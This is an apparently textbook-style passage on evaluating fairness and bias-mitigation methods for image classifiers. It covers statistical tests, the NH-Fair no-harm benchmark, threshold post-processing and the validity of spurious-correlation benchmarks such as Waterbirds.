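Testing more methods in a benchmark makes a false positive more likely. If seven methods that are no better than plain training are each tested against it at the 5% level, the probability that at least one passes is $1-0.95^7$, or 30%, when the tests are independent. Holm's correction reduces this risk by comparing the smallest of the seven p-values with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6 and so on, stopping at the first that fails.

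Across datasets, averaging raw scores lets one dataset with large differences dominate. The Friedman test avoids this by ranking the methods within each dataset and asking whether their average ranks differ more than chance would explain. With $k$ methods, $N$ datasets and $\bar R_j$ as the average rank of method $j$, the statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j \bar R_j^2-\frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

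It gives the following ranks, where 1 is best, for five of the methods that Yang and colleagues tested on 12 datasets, again without group labels.

| Method | Mean worst-group accuracy | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 59.9% | 2.96 |
| LfF | 52.9% | 4.29 |
| Resampling | 64.3% | 2.58 |
| GroupDRO | 64.5% | 2.50 |
| DFR | 66.2% | 2.67 |

The statistic is 10.6, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.03, so the five methods do not all perform alike. In a follow-up comparison of every pair (the Nemenyi test), two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are at least 1.76 apart. Only LfF and GroupDRO are that far apart, and no method is significantly better than plain training. Without LfF, the statistic drops to 0.7 and the p-value rises to 0.87, so the significant result came from LfF's poor performance.

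DFR has the highest mean but beats plain training on only six of the 12 datasets. Its largest gain is 34.1 points and its largest loss is 2.6. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which suits this comparison of two methods because it ranks the differences by size, gives a p-value of about 0.3. With 12 datasets, that is too little evidence to say that DFR would help on a typical new one, but a user whose data resembled Waterbirds would have good reason to try it.

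## Do mitigation methods beat a well-tuned plain model without harming any group?

A statistical test can show that a method narrowed the gap between two groups, but not that it helped either group. Both may have lost accuracy, with the better-off group losing more. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found that this levelling down is common among fairness methods for deep image classifiers. The methods they tested lowered accuracy for every group, especially the groups that had done best.

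MCDP, the penalty method described earlier, had this effect when Tan and colleagues tested it on HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion images, with age as the sensitive attribute. They measured AUC, the probability that the network scores a random malignant lesion higher than a random benign one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| | Worse-off age group | Better-off age group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
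| Plain training | 84.68 | 88.79 | 4.11 |
| MCDP | 80.29 | 83.39 | 3.10 |

The gap shrank by one point, but both groups lost more than four points.

Zietlow and colleagues argue that most fairness methods suit small models better than deep networks, because a deep network may fit every training image and so have no training errors to trade off between groups.

### The no-harm condition

Tan and colleagues therefore add a condition that no group may do worse than under plain training. With $h$ as the new classifier, $h_{\text{plain}}$ as the plain one and $R$ as a measure of error, it requires

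$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(h(X),Y)\mid A=a\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(h_{\text{plain}}(X),Y)\mid A=a\big]\quad\text{for every group } a$$

The result depends on how $R$ weights different errors. In the lesion example from the first section, the first classifier missed 6 cancers among younger patients and raised 8 false alarms, while the second missed 2 and raised 16. If all errors count equally, the second classifier harms younger patients, with 18 errors instead of 14. If a missed cancer counts as $c$ false alarms, the totals are $6c+8$ and $2c+16$, so the second classifier is better for these patients when $c > 2$.

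The condition also says nothing about the gap. A classifier that helps both groups satisfies it even if the better-off group gains more.

### How NH-Fair chooses which models to compare

NH-Fair, the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, applies this condition to seven image datasets.

| Dataset | Images | Label | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 200,000 | Wavy hair | Gender |
| UTKFace | 23,000 | Gender | Race (white or not) |
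| FairFace | 100,000 | Race (seven classes) | Gender |
| Facet | 30,000 | Visible face | Gender |
| HAM10000 | 10,000 | Malignant lesion | Age (divided at 60) |
| Fitz17k | 17,000 | Malignant condition | Skin type (lighter or darker) |
| Waterbirds | 11,000 | Kind of bird | Background |

The benchmark covers 13 mitigation methods. Eight have already appeared here: resampling, RandAugment, Mixup, LAFTR, GapReg, MCDP, GroupDRO and DFR. The other five are:

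- Decoupled classifiers, which are separate classifiers for each group.
- Bias Mimicking, which samples the data so that every class has the same mix of attribute values.
- FIS, which adds the training images that it expects to help most with accuracy and fairness on a validation set.
- FSCL, which trains features to be similar for images of the same class from different groups, and different for images of different classes.
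- OxonFair, which adjusts decisions after training.

Every method started from the same ResNet-18, an 18-layer CNN pretrained on ImageNet, and had a budget of 100 to 200 trial settings per dataset. The final scores are averages over five runs.

Selection has two stages. The first chooses the plain model that serves as the baseline. Tan and colleagues take the best validation accuracy that any plain model reached in each group, and combine the two values into an ideal point $(u_0,u_1)$. They then choose the plain model closest to this point, which minimizes

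$$\sqrt{(u_0-\text{accuracy}_0)^2+(u_1-\text{accuracy}_1)^2}$$

Suppose three plain models have accuracies of (92, 78), (90, 80) and (84, 82) in the two groups. The ideal point is (92, 82), and the models' distances from it are 4, 2.8 and 8, so the model with (90, 80) becomes the baseline.

The second stage sorts each method's candidate models into four zones by comparing them with this baseline. The accuracies in this table are invented.

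| Better-off group | Worse-off group | Gap | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 85 | 7 | Optimal: both groups gain |
| 94 | 81 | 13 | Optimal: both groups gain |
| 87 | 83 | 4 | Sub-optimal: only the worse-off group gains |
| 78 | 77 | 1 | Degradation: both groups lose |
| 91 | 78 | 13 | Unwanted: only the better-off group gains |

For each method, the benchmark picks the model with the smallest gap in the optimal zone, or in the sub-optimal zone if the method has no models in the optimal one. In the degradation zone, it picks the model closest to the baseline instead, because the smallest gap there could belong to a network that guesses. It never picks a model from the unwanted zone.

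### Most methods harmed at least one group

Each method's model was chosen on validation data, so the test data are used to check whether the result holds. The table counts the datasets on which each method's chosen model fell into each zone on the test data. OxonFair has results for only six datasets because it can't handle FairFace's seven classes.

| Method | Both gain | Only worse-off gains | Both lose | Only better-off gains | Same zone as in validation |
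|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| FSCL | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Mixup | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Bias Mimicking | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| LAFTR | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Resampling | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| MCDP | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| DFR | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| GroupDRO | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Decoupled classifiers | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| OxonFair | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| FIS | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
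| GapReg | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 9 | 39 | 13 | 49 |

Only 29 of the 90 results satisfy the no-harm condition, and RandAugment accounts for seven of them. In 52 results, the worse-off group performed worse than it did under plain training.

Some of these differences are tiny, and the zones don't show how large a gain or loss is. But if the methods had no effect, about as many results would fall in the optimal zone as in the degradation zone by chance. Excluding RandAugment's results, both groups gained in 22 results and both lost in 39, so the other methods harmed both groups more often than they helped both.

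Only 49 of the 90 chosen models stayed in the same zone from validation to test. DFR's models were in the optimal zone on all seven datasets in validation but on only two in the test, probably because DFR, as Kirichenko and colleagues designed it, trains its last layer on validation images, which makes its validation scores too optimistic. OxonFair also fits its adjustments to the validation data.

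Tan and colleagues conclude that most methods do not reliably beat well-tuned plain training. They used the Nemenyi test to compare the average ranks of plain training and 12 methods across seven datasets. In a comparison of this size, two average ranks must differ by about 6.9 to be significantly different, and the largest possible difference is 12. The study can therefore hardly show that the methods have no benefit.

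### Does RandAugment reduce bias?

Tan and colleagues' results support only part of their claim that RandAugment in particular consistently improves parity without losing accuracy. The worst-group column shows the lower of the two groups' scores, measured by AUC for the two medical datasets and by accuracy for the rest.

| Dataset | Worst group, plain | Worst group, RandAugment | Gap, plain | Gap, RandAugment |
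|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 83.76 | 83.89 | 6.76 | 6.80 |
| UTKFace | 91.78 | 92.19 | 2.26 | 2.34 |
| FairFace | 66.34 | 67.69 | 0.87 | 1.44 |
| Facet | 64.25 | 64.94 | 4.31 | 3.78 |
| HAM10000 | 84.68 | 84.67 | 4.11 | 4.99 |
| Fitz17k | 88.39 | 90.15 | 2.92 | 2.51 |
| Waterbirds | 84.20 | 84.52 | 2.87 | 3.14 |

With RandAugment, the worst-group score rises on six of the seven datasets and stays practically the same on HAM10000. But the gap between groups widens on five of the seven, where RandAugment mostly helped the better-off group more. It is therefore a good way to train a more accurate classifier without harming either group, but the table doesn't show that it makes the groups more equal.

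The evidence is also weaker than the number of improvements suggests, because only the worst-group gains on FairFace and Fitz17k are clearly larger than chance variation between runs would produce. The five wider gaps could also be due to chance.

The result also depends on how the models are selected. Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison using the plain and RandAugment models with the highest overall validation scores. RandAugment then widened the gap on only three datasets. On HAM10000, it narrowed the gap from 5.30 to 4.63 points, although it had widened the gap under the original selection rule. GroupDRO's effect on the worst group in HAM10000 also reversed, from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 1.6.

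A stricter test would require both groups to gain and the gap between them to shrink. By average scores, RandAugment passes on two datasets and FSCL on five. FSCL raised the worst-group score by 0.8 to 2.1 points on those five, although most of these gains could also be due to chance. It did worse than plain training on CelebA and FairFace, the two largest datasets, lowering the worst-group score by 1.2 and 1.7 points. Unlike RandAugment, FSCL needs a group label for every training image.

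Combining RandAugment with another method sometimes helped. On UTKFace, RandAugment with GroupDRO raised the worst-group score to 92.17 and narrowed the gap to 1.60, both better than plain training. On HAM10000, the same combination narrowed the gap to 3.37 but lowered the worst-group score to 83.96, below plain training.

### How well tuned was the plain baseline?

Tan and colleagues chose between two optimizers, SGD and Adam, for every method in their main comparison. They also tried plain training with AdamW and Adagrad, which did better on some datasets. On Waterbirds, Adagrad raised the worst-group accuracy of plain training from 84.20% to 87.10% and narrowed the gap from 2.87 to 1.35 points. On Fitz17k, AdamW raised the worst-group AUC from 88.39 to 90.45, slightly more than RandAugment did.

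On Waterbirds, 10 of the 13 methods have a higher worst-group accuracy than the original baseline, but only DFR and OxonFair beat plain training with Adagrad. The other methods might also have improved with Adagrad, so this doesn't prove that they are useless. The result shows that 100 to 200 trials can miss a better baseline if the range of settings excludes it.

Tan and colleagues varied the optimizer, batch size and network depth separately to find out which training choices matter most. They measured how much five scores varied on each dataset. The optimizer caused the most variation in 23 of the 35 comparisons, so they recommend tuning it first. Changing the strength of the usual weight penalty had little effect in most cases.

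Starting from ImageNet weights instead of random ones generally improved overall accuracy, especially on small datasets such as Fitz17k and Waterbirds. It also tended to help the worse-off group but did not reliably narrow the gap between groups.

Depth had no consistent effect on fairness. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy stayed between 83.50% and 83.76% for ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers. On Waterbirds, however, moving from 18 to 50 layers raised worst-group accuracy from 84.20% to 88.51%. Only two of the mitigation methods matched or exceeded that gain on ResNet-18. The method comparison used only ResNet-18, so it doesn't show whether the methods would still help the deeper network.

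### Does a larger vision-language model help?

Large vision-language models take an image and a question as input and answer in text. Tan and colleagues asked such models to classify the images without training them on the datasets. The table gives the models' accuracy and accuracy gap, both averaged over the five non-medical datasets. Model sizes are in billions of weights.

| Family | Sizes | Accuracy, smallest to largest | Gap, smallest to largest |
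|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7, 13, 34 | 68.2, 69.9, 70.8 | 3.9, 5.7, 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7, 32, 72 | 77.4, 72.7, 78.4 | 2.9, 7.7, 3.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 4, 12, 27 | 67.3, 73.5, 75.8 | 10.5, 2.1, 3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 and 4 | 11, 90, 109 | 74.5, 76.0, 78.7 | 10.1, 11.1, 5.1 |

The largest model in each family is the most accurate, but the gap nearly doubles with size in LLaVA and shrinks by two thirds in Gemma. All of these models are much weaker than current ones, so the figures provide little evidence about the gaps in today's systems.

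Some models beat the plain ResNet-18 in both groups without any mitigation method. On Waterbirds, Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters had a worst-group accuracy of 91.27%, compared with 84.20% for the ResNet-18. On CelebA, the best of the larger models reached 80.54%, below the ResNet-18's 83.76%. Tan and colleagues can't rule out that some models were pretrained on the test images.

Again, a useless classifier can get a high fairness score. The largest LLaVA model scored 97.41 on equalized odds for wavy hair in CelebA, far better than the 81.91 from plain training, but only 44.8% of its yes-or-no answers were correct.

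Prompt wording can matter more than model size. On CelebA, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters had a gap of 1.8 points when the prompt asked whether the person was wavy-haired, but 23.6 points when it asked the model to classify the hair texture as wavy or non-wavy. Most rewordings changed the results much less, but a comparison of model sizes that uses a single prompt may partly measure how each model responds to that prompt.

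### Benchmarks that ask a different question

Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2023) compared eleven algorithms in *MEDFAIR*, a benchmark of medical images, and reached a similar conclusion to NH-Fair. The mitigation methods did not significantly improve fairness over plain training, but the rule for selecting models had a significant effect.

Han, Chi and colleagues (2024) seem to disagree, because they found that one method, HSIC, had the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Their Fair Fairness Benchmark (*FFB*) tests methods that change how a model is trained, using tabular data and small images, in 45,079 experiments. Ganesh and colleagues later found that the HSIC result depends on the training configuration.

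Han and colleagues' benchmark compares methods by how little accuracy they lose as they narrow a gap, while NH-Fair tests whether a method can narrow the gap without any loss. HSIC could do best on the first benchmark and still fail NH-Fair's no-harm condition on every dataset.

NH-Fair never places GapReg in the optimal zone. On CelebA, however, GapReg cut the average equalized odds gap from 18.1 to 6.1 points, while lowering accuracy by 0.6 points in the worse-off group and 1.5 in the better-off group. Someone who needs similar error rates for men and women might accept that loss, although the equalized odds result varied considerably between runs.

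On some datasets, a plain model shows little bias for a mitigation method to remove. Han and colleagues examined plain training on 29 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, and judged the bias too small for a useful test in seven of them. On one census task, predicting whether people had moved house, the demographic parity gap between men and women was 0.18 points, with a standard deviation of 0.17, which is too small for any method to show a meaningful improvement.

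Whether a dataset is biased also depends on the metric. One of the seven, a census task about employment, had a demographic parity gap of 0.6 points between men and women but an equalized odds gap of 10.8. Excluding it makes sense in a study of demographic parity but not in one of equalized odds.

Han and colleagues also document how much the baselines in older papers differ. Five papers reported accuracies from about 68% to 85% on the Adult census data. Fairness methods probably don't explain most of that difference, so comparing one paper's fair classifier with another paper's plain one would tell us very little.

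*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2024) addresses two problems with comparing mitigation methods. The methods often use different underlying models, and they leave different gaps between groups. If one method has 84% accuracy and a 5-point gap, and another has 82% accuracy and a 1-point gap, neither is clearly better.

Unprocessing chooses group thresholds that undo a mitigation method's fairness constraint, to estimate how accurate the underlying model would be without it. Researchers can then take the most accurate underlying model, adjust its thresholds until its gap between groups matches that of a competing method, and compare the accuracy of the two. In thousands of evaluations on tabular data, adjusting thresholds this way did at least as well as every other method that could be tested.

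OxonFair, which also adjusts decisions after training, helped both groups on only one dataset in NH-Fair. This is compatible with Cruz and Hardt's finding, because the least harmful way to close a gap between groups can still do some harm. They also used tabular data, where a strong underlying model may leave less room for improvement than an image encoder does.

### When do separate thresholds do harm?

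On HAM10000, OxonFair seems to be a success. It cut the average equalized odds gap from 11.8 to 0.7 points and the demographic parity gap from 17.8 to 0.7, with practically the same AUC as plain training. But these figures probably conceal harm. If two groups have the same true and false positive rates, and $p_a$ is the share of malignant lesions in group $a$, then

$$\text{positive rate}_a=\text{FPR}+(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,p_a$$

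The demographic parity gap is therefore $(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,|p_1-p_0|$. Malignant lesions are more common in older people. If their share differed by 10 percentage points between the age groups, a demographic parity gap of 0.7 points would mean that the true positive rate was only 7 points above the false positive rate, so the classifier would label malignant lesions as malignant only slightly more often than benign ones. AUC doesn't reveal this problem because it depends only on how the network ranks lesions, not on the cut-off.

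Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, found a clear case of this in loan data, using models that predicted which borrowers in four income bands would default. Gradient boosting, a model that combines many small decision trees, predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest band as for the highest. Threshold adjustment made the two rates almost equal, but it raised predicted defaults from under 4% of borrowers overall to about 40% in every band. The true default rate was about 20%.

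Part of this jump may occur because the adjustment tool maximizes balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to defaulters and everyone else, while the original model used an ordinary cut-off. Narla did not test a model that maximized balanced accuracy without the fairness constraint, so the study doesn't show how much of the jump comes from the constraint.

The loan data are used in one of eight evaluations, covering criminal justice, income, law school, two kinds of lending, healthcare, education and a benchmark collection. The law school and benchmark collection evaluations use the same records, so there are seven independent sources. Narla adjusted the thresholds of up to three types of model in each evaluation and compared the demographic parity gap before and after.

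| Gap before adjustment | Combinations of model and evaluation | Gap shrank | Gap grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.2 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 0.05 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The adjustment helped most often where the original gap was large. In the law school data, it cut the gap from 0.351 to 0.030 for gradient boosting. In agricultural lending, it widened a gap of only 0.009 to 0.031.

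Four of the five failures in the top row come from tiny groups. The gap compares the groups with the highest and lowest positive rates, and the criminal justice test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, the gap shrank in 13 of the 14 combinations.

The remaining failure was a random forest that predicted student performance. The study had chosen its thresholds on the training data, which the forest fits almost perfectly, and the gap rose from 0.235 to 0.363. With thresholds chosen on separate data, the gap fell to 0.007.

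The evidence of harm at small gaps is weaker because it comes from only two lending datasets, and one of the three increases was from 0.018 to 0.019. A gap close to zero also has little room to shrink, so chance alone tends to raise it. Narla does not report accuracy for each group, so it is unclear how often the adjustment met the no-harm condition.

*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) reports more favourable results for threshold adjustment and other methods that adjust decisions after training, though in an unusual setting. The study trained classifiers on artificial records, generated with added noise to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. The post-training methods gave the most stable balance between fairness and accuracy. Reweighting also reduced bias reliably, but often lowered accuracy noticeably.

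### Where specialised methods help most

The strongest case for specialised methods comes from data with a strong, known spurious correlation. NH-Fair contains one such dataset, Waterbirds, but its overall accuracy gap greatly understates the bias. After plain training, overall accuracy differed by only 2.87 points between the two backgrounds, but the equalized odds score was 66.53, which means that accuracy within each class differed by an average of 33.5 points between backgrounds.

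The accuracy gap is small because the errors nearly cancel out. The network does better on landbirds over land and on waterbirds over water. Let $d_L$ and $d_W$ be these two advantages. Since 77.8% of the test images show landbirds and each class is split equally between backgrounds, the published scores imply

$$\tfrac12(d_L+d_W)=33.5,\qquad |0.778\,d_L-0.222\,d_W|\le 2.87$$

So $d_W$ is between 49 and 55 points, which means plain training did about 50 points worse on waterbirds over land than on waterbirds over water. A no-harm condition that groups images by background alone doesn't measure this gap.

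RandAugment, which makes the training images more varied, reduced the average difference within classes only from 33.5 to 31.0 points. DFR, a specialised mitigation method, reduced it to 2.2 points and improved accuracy on both backgrounds.

The same contrast appears on CelebA when the task changes. In NH-Fair, where the label was wavy hair and the groups were men and women, GroupDRO lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.3 points. In the study by Sagawa and colleagues, where the label was blond hair and the groups were the four combinations of hair colour and gender, it more than doubled worst-group accuracy. Unlike NH-Fair's task, theirs has a very small group, blond men, whose accuracy they measured separately.

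Sarridis and colleagues tested 12 methods on image datasets with strong, known biases. In their version of CelebA, blond hair and gender match the usual pairing in 90% of images. UrbanCars has two misleading cues, the background and a second object beside the car, and each matches the type of car in 95% of images. For some of the methods, the table shows accuracy on the combination of label and bias attributes where the method did worst.

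| Method | Uses bias labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAdd | Yes | 89.0% | 94.0% | 84.6% |
| Domain-independent training | Yes | 84.9% | 91.6% | 86.1% |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 48.9% | 66.4% | 20.0% |
| MAVias | No | 84.9% | 95.9% | 80.8% |
| LfF | No | 58.6% | 94.4% | 46.9% |
| SoftCon | No | 34.3% | 47.0% | 34.7% |

BAdd feeds features that represent the bias into training, so that the main network is less likely to learn them. MAVias uses pretrained models to describe each image in words, then trains the main network to rely less on what the irrelevant words describe. SoftCon trains the network to produce similar features for images of the same class, especially when the images' bias features differ.

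The differences are far larger than those in NH-Fair and much too large to be noise. On CelebA, BAdd beats SoftCon by 55 points. It also beats GroupDRO there, apparently without lowering accuracy in the other three combinations. The published averages imply accuracy of about 92% for BAdd and 91% for GroupDRO in those three, so almost all of the difference between the two methods is in the worst combination.

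The comparison has no result for plain training, however, so it can't show how much any method gained. This matters most on Waterbirds, where six of the 12 methods scored between 94% and 96%. A plain network with the same training settings might have scored well too.

Sarridis and colleagues also took method-specific settings from the original papers instead of tuning them for each dataset. In their tests, GroupDRO scored 66.4% on Waterbirds, 24 points below what Izmailov and colleagues achieved with it on the same type of network. The low score may be a result of the settings, since Sarridis and colleagues trained for 100 epochs with only a weak penalty on large weights.

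On UrbanCars, a method has to deal with two cues at once, the background and a second object. GroupDRO and two other methods that use bias labels did poorly, and Sarridis and colleagues attribute this to the methods being designed for a single cue. MAVias did better than all three without labels for either cue.

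## Do results on constructed bias hold for real bias?

Some specialised methods did well on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, which contain strong biases that researchers added deliberately. A hospital or bank needs to know whether the same methods would help with its own data, where nobody chose the bias and its strength is usually unknown. If results on constructed bias carry over to real data, they should at least carry over between benchmarks.

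### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues had published for many methods on several benchmarks. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA, and were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects, plants and animals in contexts such as grass, water and dim light. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

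This reversal depends on the setting. When Yang and colleagues withheld group labels from both training and validation, DFR was the best method on both benchmarks. Across plain training and the 16 methods they compared, the correlation between results on the two benchmarks is 0.39, but it falls to −0.12 if DFR is excluded.

The NICO++ scores are also coarse. In the same comparison, three methods scored exactly 25.0% or 33.3% with no variation between seeds, which suggests that the worst group has only a few test images. If so, classifying one more or one fewer image correctly could move a method several places in the ranking.

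A real difference between the datasets probably contributes too. NICO++ has 60 classes, and some combinations of class and context have no training images at all. Yang and colleagues trained only the final layer on balanced data, as in DFR. Worst-group accuracy rose by 8.1 points on datasets where a spurious correlation was the main defect, but fell by 0.4 points on datasets whose test images had attributes missing from training. The encoder may lack the features that the final layer needs for those images.

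### Three tests of a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three tests of whether a benchmark can measure how well methods handle spurious correlations. First, plain training must do worse on some groups than on others, as measured by the standard deviation of accuracy across groups, since otherwise there is nothing to mitigate. Second, different methods must get different worst-group accuracies, as measured by the standard deviation across methods.

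The third test is whether benchmarks with similar spurious correlations give similar results. This requires measuring how much a spurious correlation matters on each benchmark. The statistical link between label and attribute isn't enough, because a network can exploit it only if the attribute is detectable in the input. If the backgrounds in Waterbirds were pure noise, each image would still have the background label "land" or "water", but the network couldn't use the link between background and bird type.

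Bell and colleagues therefore compare two versions of the same network, one with plain training and one with reweighted groups. Let $p(y_i\mid x_i)$ be the probability that a network gives to the correct label of test image $i$. If the images are independent, the probability of all the correct labels in the worst group is the product of these values. The statistic $K$ is the log of the ratio between the two networks' products:

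$$K=\log\frac{\prod_i p_{\text{reweighted}}(y_i\mid x_i)}{\prod_i p_{\text{plain}}(y_i\mid x_i)}=\sum_i\big[\log p_{\text{reweighted}}(y_i\mid x_i)-\log p_{\text{plain}}(y_i\mid x_i)\big]$$

Since $-\log p$ is the usual classification loss, $K$ is how much reweighting lowers the loss in the worst group. The published values are presumably averages per image, because a sum over hundreds of images would normally be much larger. For example, if the plain network gives a waterbird on land a probability of 0.20 of being a waterbird and the reweighted network gives it 0.75, the loss falls by $\log(0.75 / 0.20) = 1.32$, which is the value for Waterbirds.

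Bell and colleagues use $K$ for the third test. They correlate the methods' scores for each pair of benchmarks, then check whether this correlation falls as the difference in $K$ grows. The last column of the table shows how much it falls per unit of $K$, so higher is better. All values are for a ResNet-50.

| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Fall in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
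| CelebA (blond hair) | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| Coloured digits | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

NICO++ has the lowest value of all, −0.47, so reweighting made its worst group worse.

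Bell and colleagues built two of these datasets to check the statistic. Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, has the same $K$ as the original. In Animals vs. Plants, the label correlates with whether the photograph comes from Asia or Europe, which is hard to see in the image, and $K$ is low. Adding noise to the backgrounds in Waterbirds lowered $K$, while adding it to the birds raised $K$. Replacing reweighting with GroupDRO hardly changed the values.

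They conclude that ImageNetBG fails all three tests and that Animals vs. Plants and the sentence-pair dataset MultiNLI both fail the third. ImageNetBG may fail partly because this version has no background labels, which leaves its nine classes as its "groups".

Bell and colleagues give no cut-offs for the tests, and Animals vs. Plants passes the second test with a spread only slightly larger than that of ImageNetBG, which fails. The third test is also partly circular. $K$ measures how much reweighting helps, and several of the methods are forms of reweighting or resampling, so similar methods should do well on benchmarks with a similar $K$ almost by construction.

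$K$ also responds to defects other than spurious correlations. Reweighting groups gives more weight to a rare class, for example, and that alone can raise $K$. CheXpert, which consists of real X-rays, has almost the same $K$ as Waterbirds, but Yang and colleagues classify it as having scarce attributes and unequal classes, without a marked spurious correlation. The similar values therefore don't necessarily mean that Waterbirds is realistic.

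### The most relevant benchmark depends on the network

$K$ compares two trained versions of one network, so its value depends on both the dataset and the network. Bell and colleagues warn that values from a ResNet can't be compared with values from BERT, the language model they used for text. The same problem arises between image networks. For example, a company might find that its data have a $K$ close to that of Waterbirds with a ResNet-50, but close to that of MetaShift with a vision transformer.

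*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes an attempt to use Waterbirds with three kinds of pretrained image model, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP. None of them seemed to pick up the correlation between bird and background, so the researchers dropped the dataset from their evaluation. Waterbirds might therefore fail even the first test with such models, which fits the earlier finding that worst-group accuracy on the dataset depends heavily on pretraining.

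New methods are still tested on the older combination of datasets and network. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) tests its method on Waterbirds, MetaShift and NICO++ with a pretrained ResNet-50. Of these three datasets, Bell and colleagues found a high $K$ only for Waterbirds with that network. A gain on MetaShift or NICO++ may therefore come from better features or more varied images rather than less reliance on a shortcut.

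### Choosing a method by the nearest benchmark

Bell and colleagues use $K$ to choose a mitigation method. A user computes $K$ for their own data, finds the valid benchmark with the closest value, and adopts the method that did best on it. The usual alternative is to take the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which was GroupDRO in their experiments. A third option is to take the method with the best average over the valid benchmarks only, which was resampling.

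They tested the recipe by treating each benchmark in turn as the user's data. They also tried it on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world, with 42 classes and regions as the groups. The benchmark closest to Dollar Street was NICO++, where the best method was focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

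| User's data | Best on average, all benchmarks | Best on average, valid benchmarks | Best on the closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| CheXpert | 71.8% | 74.2% | 74.0% |
| Citybirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Coloured digits | 70.8% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| MetaShift | 75.9% | 80.0% | 72.3% |
| NICO++ | 33.3% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
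| Dollar Street | 58.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% |

Following the closest benchmark gave the best result on four datasets and tied for best on NICO++. Averaged over all eight datasets, however, it scored 71.8%, against 72.3% for always using resampling and 71.5% for always using GroupDRO. The loss on MetaShift outweighs the small gains elsewhere. MetaShift's closest valid benchmark was the coloured digits, whose $K$ is 0.62 higher, so the recipe may work better with more benchmarks to choose from.

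On Dollar Street, the gain over GroupDRO is 0.6 points, too little to show that the recipe works on real data. The low $K$ there may be the more useful result. Bell and colleagues point out that better methods against spurious correlations won't help much if these correlations are not the main reason for poor accuracy in some regions.

### How strong and how common is real bias?

In *Rethinking Debiasing*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the data without training a network. They described bias with two numbers, its magnitude and prevalence.

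Magnitude belongs to a single value $a$ of the attribute, such as a water background. It measures how far the distribution of labels among examples with that value differs from the distribution in the whole dataset:

$$\text{magnitude}(a)=KL\big(P(y)\,\|\,P(y\mid a)\big)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{P(y\mid a)}$$

Take a label with two equally common classes. If the cue predicts the label 95% of the time, the magnitude is

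$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.95}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.05}\approx0.83$$

in units called nats, which come from using natural logarithms. If the cue is right only 60% of the time, the same formula gives 0.02. The number grows without limit as the cue approaches certainty, so it separates strong biases from each other more sharply than a percentage does.

Prevalence is the share of examples whose attribute value has a magnitude above some threshold $\theta$:

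$$\text{prevalence}=\sum_{a:\ \text{magnitude}(a)>\theta}P(a)$$

With a threshold of 0.1 nats, a cue for a balanced two-class label counts as biased only if it predicts the label correctly at least 71% of the time. At that threshold, the benchmarks that Kuang and colleagues examined have a prevalence of 1, meaning that every example carries a biased cue. The prevalence is 0.08 for COCO, a collection of everyday photographs where skateboards appear mostly with men. With race as the attribute, it is 0.15 for COMPAS, which contains the scores that a commercial tool gave to defendants in the United States.

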